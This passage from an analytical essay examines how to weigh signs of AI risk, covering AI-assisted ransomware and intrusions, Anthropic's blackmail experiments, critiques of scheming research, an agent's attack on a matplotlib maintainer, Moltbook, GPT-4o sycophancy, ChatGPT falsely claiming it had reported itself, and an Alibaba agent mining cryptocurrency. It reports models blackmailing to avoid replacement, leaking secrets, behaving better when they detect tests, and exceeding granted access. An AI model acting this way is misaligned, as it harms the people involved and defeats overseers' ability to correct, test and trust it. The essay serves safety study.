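Anthropic described such a case in its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025. A user in Britain relied on Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that he seemed unable to build or fix the complex parts without Claude's help. A reviewer who read only his questions could easily have mistaken him for a struggling student.

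The report also covers North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at large American companies and earn money for their government. Anthropic found that many could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet they kept their jobs. In both cases, the people did lack skill, but this was no longer much of an obstacle.

In *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, describes a case from early 2026 involving a Russian-speaking intruder, or possibly a small group, who used commercial AI services. In about five weeks, the intruder got into more than 600 firewalls, the devices meant to keep intruders out of a network, in more than 55 countries. Moses judged the intruder's technical ability to be limited.

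The intruder succeeded against organisations that had neglected basic protections, but mostly failed against better-defended ones and moved on to easier targets. Amazon could describe this because the intruder had made a beginner's mistake by leaving working files where its researchers could find them.

The intruder's clumsiness was a fair sign that he posed little danger to any one target that took ordinary precautions, but not that he posed little danger to all targets together. Suppose an attacker fails 99.5% of the time. A reviewer who watches a few of his attempts fail will take him for a hopeless amateur. If he can try only three targets, he will probably get nowhere, but if software lets him try 100,000, he will get into about 500.

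#### Many still fail

Some harmful projects need more than knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical biology tasks. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. However, the AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, and models newer than the mid-2025 ones tested may help more.

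Failure is also less reassuring if the person keeps trying. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made several attempts to spread biological agents. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011) describes a series of failures, some absurd, that caused no known deaths. An observer in 1993 could reasonably have thought the cult's members incompetent, but in 1995 they used a chemical weapon on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

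Someone who is careless in one part of a crime can also be competent in another. In 1993 a bomb in a rented van killed six people at the World Trade Center in New York. One of the bombers then went back to the rental company to ask for his deposit, which helped the FBI arrest him.

#### What clumsiness is still worth

Beginners' mistakes, like a melodramatic tone, should lower a reviewer's estimate of the danger only if they are rarer in the cases that matter, which here are those where the user would succeed. Suppose 8% of users who appear to be planning a break-in would succeed. Before AI models could help, perhaps one in ten successful intruders would have asked beginners' questions, compared with eight in ten of those who failed. The questions would then have a likelihood ratio of one eighth and lower the probability of success from 8% to about 1%. If AI now helps enough beginners that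 half of successful intruders ask such questions, the ratio is five eighths, and the probability falls only to about 5%.

These numbers are invented, but the direction is probably right, and the size of the change depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | What a beginner lacks | How far his mistakes should reassure a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A shooting | Very little, once he has a gun | Hardly at all |
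| Break-ins at poorly protected organisations | Mostly knowledge, which AI can supply | A little, since he can try thousands |
| A break-in at one well-defended organisation | Experience and judgement | Somewhat, but less as AI models improve |
| A biological weapon | Practical skill, materials and a laboratory | Considerably, though the stakes may justify a check anyway |

The first row matters most for cases like Tumbler Ridge. School attackers are often teenagers, and nothing in the Secret Service's studies suggests that they have to be clever, though reviewers may feel that a confused or childish user is less likely to kill.

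A user's persistence is probably a better guide to their intent than their skill. Someone who is joking has little reason to return four evenings in a row with the same error message. The man who sold ransomware repeatedly needed help fixing it, and each request was further evidence that he meant to finish. A lack of skill can even make intent easier to see, because an unskilled user has to ask for help that an expert wouldn't need.

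A user's lack of skill also makes a company's milder measures more effective. An expert who loses access to Claude can carry on without it, but a man who can't fix his own ransomware is stuck until he finds another model that will help. Refusing his requests and closing his account may therefore prevent more harm than the same steps would against a skilled criminal.

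## What does theatrical or staged AI behaviour show?

A threat from an AI model may not be serious, just as a person who describes a shooting to a chatbot may be joking or writing a thriller rather than planning one. Models readily play the part a prompt gives them, so a threat may show only that a model can write a convincing villain. Some of the best-known examples also come from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour.

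### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) describes tests of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw email at an invented company and could send messages without anyone's approval. Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails it read showed that the company was adopting a more global strategy, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a model that shared the new goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

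The researchers ran this scene 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately. In one version, the model faced replacement but had no goal to defend. In another, a supposed rival company asked for secret blueprints, and the model's goal conflicted with its employer's, with no threat of replacement.

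| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflicting goal | Blackmail: threat only | Leaked blueprints: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints once in 100 runs.

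The differences between the columns are more informative than the 96%. GPT-4.1 often blackmailed Kyle when it had a goal to defend but never without one, which suggests that it was taking a strong instruction too far. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed him even without an assigned goal, which is harder to explain as obedience. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him in either version but leaked the blueprints in 44% of runs, so a model that passes one dramatic test may fail another.

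The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They implied that employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the board was out of reach and that his likely successors agreed with him, which left blackmail as the only apparent option. Anthropic acknowledges that real work usually offers more options. It also suspects a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off later. A model that finds an email about an affair next to one about a shutdown may treat the affair as something it is supposed to use.

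#### When the model called the scene real

In a further experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before acting. In 500 runs, it wrote that the scene was a test 64.8% of the time and that it was real 21.4% of the time, and did not decide in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it had written that the scene was real and 6.5% of those where it had written that it was a test.

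The model blackmailed less often when it called the scenario a test than when it called it real. This counts against the idea that it was simply playing along with a scenario it recognised as staged, because it should then have blackmailed more often after calling it a test. But the researchers didn't choose which runs the model would call real. In some runs, reading the emails carefully might have led it both to notice the staging and to reject blackmail, without either causing the other. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions.

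The notice itself seems to have greatly changed the model's behaviour. The percentages imply about 59 cases of blackmail in the "real" runs and 21 in the "test" runs. Even if the model had blackmailed Kyle in all 69 undecided runs, the overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage also cut the rate, from 96% to 37%. The behaviour was therefore common in this scene but very sensitive to wording.

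A better experiment would vary how real the scene looked. Researchers could bury the two important emails among thousands of dull ones in half the runs, leave the staging obvious in the other half, and compare how often the behaviour occurred.

### Lessons from the apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise this experiment and many like it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They compare research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

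A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers were delighted, but they had no estimate of how often two signs would fit together by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, recorded and counted everything signed by his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" began "Give orange me give eat orange" and continued in the same way. He seemed to be making signs until somebody gave him the orange, rather than using grammar.

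Summerfield and colleagues object that much of the evidence in research on AI scheming is anecdotal, that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, that their theories are weak or unclear, and that researchers overstate their findings.

Their example of a misleading anecdote is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The story usually leaves out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Anthropic's experiment is less open to this criticism because it reports how often each model misbehaved as well as quoting the most alarming emails.

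Anthropic also ran a control condition, which showed that the models did not blackmail people just because they had come across a secret. But it removed every motive at once, so it could not show whether a dull conflict would have had the same effect as a dramatic one. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between the two, yet some shutdown experiments have much the same structure.

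The objection about theory is stronger. Unless researchers agree on what counts as scheming, they can't easily distinguish it from following instructions. If a prompt tells a model to pursue a goal and leaves only one way to achieve it, the model may be following its instructions as it interprets them when it takes that option. The version of the test without an assigned goal partly answers this objection for Claude Opus 4, but the scenario still pointed towards blackmail.

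Summerfield and colleagues object to phrases such as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions" as overstatement. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. This is a fair warning about what a model's words reveal, but an AI agent, unlike an actor with a prop gun, may have real tools, such as a working email account. If it uses them while playing a blackmailer, a real person will receive the threat.

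#### What a staged test can still show

Summerfield and colleagues give reasons to expect scheming in future models, including that human writing is full of deceitful plans a model could copy. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

A staged test can be informative even when its setup is unrealistic. No driver would choose to hit the wall in a crash test, but the test still shows what happens to the car in a collision. It doesn't measure how often drivers crash. Similarly, Anthropic's experiment shows that certain models would blackmail someone under a particular kind of pressure. To estimate the number of real cases, a company would also need to know how often that pressure occurs. Suppose a model blackmailed someone at the experiment's rate of 96% in sessions that contained a planned replacement, a damaging secret and no other way out. If one in a million working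 sessions were like this, there would be about one case per million sessions. If such sessions were a thousand times rarer, there would be about one case per billion.

One reply to the critics is that scheming would be so harmful that people should accept weak evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues answer that adjusting an assessment to suit the stakes leads to groupthink. They are right that the stakes should not change a safety team's estimate of how likely scheming is. But the stakes should affect how high that estimate must be before the team acts, so the team can reasonably act even when it thinks the probability is low.

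### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case outside the laboratory in which a model had behaved like this. A possible case came in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting program matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent with the account name crabby-rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a model work online with little supervision. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners.

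The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long. According to The Decoder, the agent had researched his background and portrayed him as a gatekeeper who felt threatened. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

The attack would mainly be a case of misuse if a person had ordered it, and a case of misalignment if nobody had. Shambaugh found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours into this stretch. He calls this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that no person was typing everything, since a person would have needed to sleep, but it is much weaker evidence about whether someone ordered the attack,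 since the agent's owner could have done that in one short message. Shambaugh himself thought it was still unclear whether anyone had.

The owner then came forward anonymously. They said they had not asked for the attack or read it beforehand, and that they usually sent the agent only a few words, such as "respond how you want". They also shared the file that set the agent's personality, known in OpenClaw as its "soul". The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

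The owner had an obvious reason to play down their part, and left the agent running for six days after the attack. Nobody has independently confirmed that the file is genuine. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are one man's estimates, but they show how unsure he still is, which readers could not have learned from a confident account.

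The case partly answers the objection that models misbehave only in contrived scenarios, because no researcher had arranged it and the agent could have moved on to another project. If the file is genuine, the agent may still have been role-playing a proud programmer who never backs down, but the harm to Shambaugh was the same either way.

However, this is a single case, and nobody knows how many agents had their code rejected that month and did nothing. Without that number, we can't tell whether agents attack after one rejection in ten or one in a million, which would be very different tendencies. The owner had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. That makes it hard for any developer to learn whether its model wrote the attack.

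For the victims, Shambaugh is right that who was responsible matters less than people suppose, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. A safety team still needs to know, because it would ban an owner who ordered the attack but would have to change a model that produced it unprompted. If the owner did order it, the team may need to do both, because a model that writes such an attack on request has failed to refuse.

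### The prophets of Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, produced much more dramatic material. Agents appeared to debate whether they were conscious, start a religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos against humanity and invent a secret language. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out how much of this came from people. Agents on OpenClaw normally wake on a schedule to check the site, so an agent nobody is prompting should post at fairly regular intervals. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take half an hour, scores about 0.13. One that posts five times in ten minutes and once more two days later scores about 2. Li treated scores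 below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% looked human-influenced, 15.3% looked autonomous and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six popular themes to the accounts that first posted about them, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six accounts by their timing. Four accounts picked at random from all those classified would have about an even chance of including none that was clearly autonomous (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Li also had no confirmed examples of prompted and unprompted posts to check the method against, and a person can post irregularly through an agent for many reasons, including testing the agent.

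More evidence comes from a security breach that took the site offline for about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The share of posts expressing hostility to humanity fell from 0.43% before the breach to 0.06% afterwards, which Li takes as a sign that people had been keeping the theme going. That may be right, but the theme could also have faded on its own within a week. Li also describes the restart inconsistently, saying in one place that the human-influenced agents returned first and in another that the scheduled agents resumed before people came back.

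Li also cites more direct evidence. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's supposed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that a person could post as any agent. A researcher traced several viral screenshots and found that some came from marketing accounts and others showed posts that did not exist, so those screenshots are not evidence of what an AI meant.

An agent that posts without prompting may still be following instructions someone wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an owner's files can set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, so a harmful post may not reflect the agent's own aims. Moltbook's instructions also suggested topics, including "AI/agent life". *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the site's first two months, concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether a given agent is autonomous.

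Later research suggests that an agent's originality may be a sign of human involvement. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed about 30,000 regularly active agents and found that their posts became more repetitive, and slightly more like other agents' posts, over the weeks. A minority stayed original. Interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53 linked this originality to owners who valued novelty, supplied unusual material and changed it when the agent became dull. These samples were small, and the study can't show that the owners caused the difference. Still, a startling post on Moltbook is at least as likely to result from an attentive owner as from an agent with unusual plans.

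What an agent does with its tools is usually a better guide to the danger than how sinister it sounds. A safety team that judged by tone would have worried more about the manifesto on Moltbook than about the agent that attacked Shambaugh. An agent can write a manifesto in a single output, and it affects nobody in particular. The agent that attacked Shambaugh found details about him, wrote an attack on him and put it where his colleagues would see it.

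### Telling role-play from a tendency

Theatrical behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The model may be *role-playing* a part that the prompt gave it. It may be *imitating fiction*, continuing a familiar story that the situation resembles even though nobody assigned it a part. Or it may have a *stable tendency* to behave this way across many situations, including ones that resemble no story. These explanations can overlap, since a model might have a stable tendency to overplay any part it is given.

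Experiments can tell them apart in a way that the wording of a single reply can't. The engineer whose model wrote "Soon they will sleep, and I will not" while adding up a hotel's invoices should first run the same invoices many times. If a sinister line appears in 12 of 500 runs, she has a rate of 2.4% to compare with other versions.

Next she changes the story. If the invoices come from a hotel called the Overlook, the name of the haunted hotel in Stephen King's novel *The Shining*, she can rename it the Seaview. If the sinister lines then disappear, the model was probably imitating fiction. Anthropic also varied the story in the blueprint test, by giving Claude Opus 4 eight different goals. The model sometimes leaked the documents with every goal, but the rate ranged from 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when its goal was to protect individual autonomy.

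She should also look for cues in the instructions. If they call the model "the tireless guardian of the night", she can replace this with "bookkeeping assistant". In the blackmail scene, the equivalent change would be to let the model contact the board or to leave out the affair. If a model has an honest way to object and still makes a threat, that is much stronger evidence of a tendency than a threat made with no alternative.

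A control condition should differ from the worrying version in only one respect. To test whether the model is reacting to the night-time hotel setting or just to strange instructions, an engineer could give it equally florid instructions for a garden centre. Someone who doesn't know which version produced each reply should score them, because an engineer who expects menace may read it into a remark about locking the greenhouse. The trainers in Herbert Terrace's study of the chimpanzee Nim made a similar mistake.

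A clean test result may also prove little. If a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of passing every run. A model that misbehaves at a rate of one in 10,000 would almost certainly pass too, and would still produce about 100 cases in a million sessions.

Finally, she should look for the behaviour elsewhere. If the model really is working against the hotel, the evidence may be in altered totals, hidden payments or requests for access it doesn't need, none of which has to sound sinister. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up the blackmail research in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which describes newer models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. These were still experiments, but most of the failures were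 undramatic, which makes imitation of a famous story a less likely explanation.

The same tests work for a strange remark that a user or tester has complained about, if somebody kept the exact prompt. They take little effort when an engineer can rerun a model hundreds of times, an advantage that officers studying Jericho Wall did not have.

Finding a theatrical cause doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Companies do replace AI models and executives do have affairs, so a similar situation could arise in real use. If a model threatens an executive because the emails resemble a thriller, the executive still receives the threat. The cause mainly affects the remedy. An owner can rewrite a bad role in a minute, whereas imitation of fiction may call for different training. A stable tendency to harm people is a reason to keep the model away from important work until its developer finds a way to change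 that tendency.

### What training changed

Anthropic later tried to train this kind of misbehaviour out of its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes these attempts, which also help show what the blackmail test measured.

Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented temptations similar to those in the tests brought its blackmail rate close to zero. But *Teaching Claude Why* reports that, in situations unlike its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. The comparison is imperfect, because those models differ in other ways too. Even so, a near-zero score on tests resembling its training did not show that the wider problem had gone.

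Another method was to train a model to give people good advice about difficult ethical dilemmas. In these training examples, the person faced the temptation and the model only advised them. This training also improved results on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that it worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. That fits the results, though the model could also have learned from the advice what sort of character it was supposed to be.

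They also trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, together with fictional stories about an AI that behaves well. The combination could reduce misbehaviour in the staged dilemmas by more than a factor of three. This result doesn't show how much the stories contributed, because they were used together with the documents. But if training on stories about well-behaved AIs helps to make a model behave better, it would be surprising if a century of stories about murderous ones had no effect. So even if a model did pick up a threat from a film, that may be a poor reason to ignore the threat.

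### When calm behaviour misleads

A safety team that learns to discount melodramatic behaviour may start to treat its absence as a sign of safety. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate was not reassuring to anyone who also looked at its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better in the runs it had called a test. If a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

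In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique, reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. A record that shows no alarming behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than it would be if monitors could reliably see what the model was doing and why.

Calm behaviour can be much weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a safe model would behave calmly in 99% of test runs, and a dangerous one that usually recognises tests would do so in 95%. A calm run is then only 1.04 times as likely from the safe model, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change the team's estimate of the model's safety. Hundreds of calm runs would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they aren't independent if the same clue reveals the test every time. The team would learn more from a few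 runs that look like ordinary work than from another hundred set in the same invented company.

Politeness is particularly easy to mistake for improvement. After the agent attacked Shambaugh, its owner told it that it "should act more professional". An agent that followed this advice might stop attacking people, or it might attack them more politely. Someone would have to reject its code again and watch what it did to find out which.

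## What happened when odd AI behaviour was first reported informally?

An engineer can rerun a strange reply hundreds of times, but only after somebody reports it. The first person to notice is often a customer with a complaint or a colleague with a hunch and no figures. Five cases between 2022 and 2026 show what companies did with early signs like these, including one that came from a firewall rather than a person. The selection is biased because it includes only cases in which somebody eventually found something, so it can't show how often such signs turn out to be right.

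### A rude chatbot called Sydney

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Microsoft was testing the bot as a chat feature for its search engine, Bing. In Gupta's account, quoted in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the bot "became rude" when Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia, and when Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Willison (2023) quotes another reply, in which the bot called itself "perfect and superior".

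The bot's prediction was nearly right. A customer service representative asked Gupta, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Microsoft had not publicised the test, so the representative may never have heard of the product.

The complaint was easy to doubt for other reasons too. The replies read like bad science fiction, and nobody at Microsoft knew Gupta. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Gupta had sworn at the bot and threatened it, so a reader could easily have concluded that Gupta had provoked it. The AI expert Gary Marcus thought the exchange was a hoax when he first saw it three months later.

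People inside Microsoft had better reasons to believe the report. Sydney was the company's internal code name for the feature, which a prankster would have been unlikely to guess. Futurism found other reports of the bot in the same thread, including one from a user who wrote that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. If the company had kept records of the test, someone could also have looked up the conversation.

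Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, 76 days after the complaint. Within days the chatbot was threatening users, and it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and limited how many messages a user could exchange with it. Ben Schmidt, who works for a data-mapping company, drew attention to Gupta's post only on 20 February. Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were genuine. But they closely resemble replies that other people saw in February, which Gupta can't have copied in November.

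Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive, said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type" during testing, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. He may have been sincere the first time, because complaints that support workers don't recognise never reach the people who count them.

Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Gupta had found it in a trial with real users, which companies run to find problems that lab tests miss. If the right engineer had read the post, Microsoft could have limited session length before the launch, or it might have decided that a few angry users were no reason for delay.

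### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new version in what they call a "vibe check". Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which means flattering people and agreeing with them too much.

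OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite this vague unease. The model had done well on the company's standard tests of behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

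The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. People often like a chatbot that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model would probably have done well in the A/B test too. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI used to train the model. The A/B test used the same kind of rating, so it partly checked whether the training had worked, and couldn't show whether training on those ratings was a good idea. The testers judged the model on something other than user ratings.

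OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model, which was flattering people, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

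OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), an independent software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates early and would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

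OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it leaves out how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A remark in April that the model felt off would have been nearly useless as a warning if testers had said the same about every update, but it deserved at least a few days' delay if they had said it only once. During the delay, testers could have put the same questions to the old and new versions and marked the replies they disliked, to work out what was bothering them.

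### Allan Brooks writes to OpenAI

Withdrawing the update did not end the problem. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi, and ChatGPT soon told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world (Michigan Public (2026)). By the end, he believed he had found a formula of limitless potential and that the technology the world depends on was in imminent danger. The conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words.

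Brooks had no history of mental illness. After about three weeks, he escaped the delusion with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then confronted ChatGPT, which told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that the session had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". This was false, because ChatGPT had no way to escalate a conversation.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the whole conversation and published an analysis in October. Wilkins writes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler began to doubt his own expertise. He knew that ChatGPT couldn't report itself, but it was so insistent that he asked OpenAI whether this had changed, and the company confirmed that it hadn't. A user with less experience might reasonably have believed that ChatGPT had already reported itself,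 when no report had been made.

Brooks wrote to OpenAI several times. He described the psychological harm in detail and included excerpts from the conversation (Nolan, 2025). *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) summarises Adler's finding that OpenAI's support staff sent largely generic answers, including advice on how to change ChatGPT's personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the team responsible for users' safety.

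It is unclear why the support team gave Brooks's messages so little weight. OpenAI's statement to Nolan described improvements to ChatGPT and did not mention the team. Perhaps they had too many messages to read any of them closely. They may also have considered Brooks unreliable, since by his own account he had recently believed extraordinary things that weren't true. But he was now reporting that he had been wrong, and OpenAI could have checked his excerpts against the conversation itself without having to trust him.

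According to Adler, OpenAI also had software that could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but its results weren't connected to any process that would have led someone to act. The company therefore had both automated evidence and a detailed complaint about the same conversation, but nobody put them together until an outsider did, roughly four months after Brooks recovered.

Adler had left OpenAI with a public warning about the industry's approach to safety, so he was not a neutral reader. He also picked this conversation because a newspaper had already written about it, so it can't show how the support team treats an ordinary complaint. But OpenAI has copies of the replies and could easily correct his account of them.

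### Goblins

Other odd reports are about trivial things. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

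Staff found this funny, and the company was not especially alarmed. That was reasonable, because a word can become nearly three times as common and still be rare, and a model does no harm by comparing a software bug to a little goblin.

A few months later, mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again, this time comparing different groups of users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). If the model had just been copying an internet trend, they should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

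The habit began in training, where OpenAI used a reward that favoured playful language to teach the Nerdy personality. Researchers compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they examined, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without. The model learned to mention goblins, and some of its goblin-filled answers then went into later training data, which strengthened the habit.

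OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of the creatures rose in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. The researchers also found that the model mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, though most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first check. It removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tried that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress them.

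The goblins themselves mattered little, but a reward meant for one personality had changed how the model wrote for everyone, and the usual tests had not revealed it. The same process could spread a worse habit that sounds less silly and is harder to count, such as agreeing with people or overstating the certainty of an answer. The first researcher's request also remained useful, even though the first check led nowhere, because it gave OpenAI an early measurement for comparison.

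### The alerts about ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper about an AI agent called ROME, describes an incident at Alibaba in which the first warning came from a firewall. Early one morning, it flagged a burst of security violations from the servers where the team was training the agent. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

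The team took the alerts seriously but misread them as signs of a badly configured network or an outside intruder. These were sensible first guesses, because criminals often break into servers to mine cryptocurrency, and few engineers had seen an AI agent mine it unprompted.

But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agent's work and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with the agent using tools and running code. The records showed that the agent itself had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used the team's processors for mining. Neither action was requested or required for its tasks.

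The timing is good evidence against a separate intruder, who would have had little reason to act only when the agent did. It is weaker evidence about why the agent acted, since somebody could, for instance, have hidden instructions in material the agent read. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a forum post about the paper, claims the agent decided that money would help it finish its task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests it was pursuing a higher reward. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training and gives no clear motive.

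Readers who replied to the forum post were more cautious. One noticed that the passage appears in a part of the paper about preparing training data, and wondered whether the behaviour came from one of the older models used to teach ROME. Another quoted a follow-up, supposedly from Alibaba, which said that a model investigating unusual activity on a server had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to make the scenario more suspicious. If that is accurate, the mining was closer to role-play than to theft, but the follow-up is second-hand and wouldn't obviously explain the outside connection.

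The paper doesn't include how long the team took to find the cause. The researchers posted it on 31 December 2025, but described the incident deep inside a long account of how they built the agent. Outsiders took about two months to notice, and the incident reached the news only on 7 March 2026, with Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). By then the team had tightened the agent's restrictions and created training examples of safe behaviour. Other developers could have used those two months to check their own firewalls.

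### Letters about awakened AI

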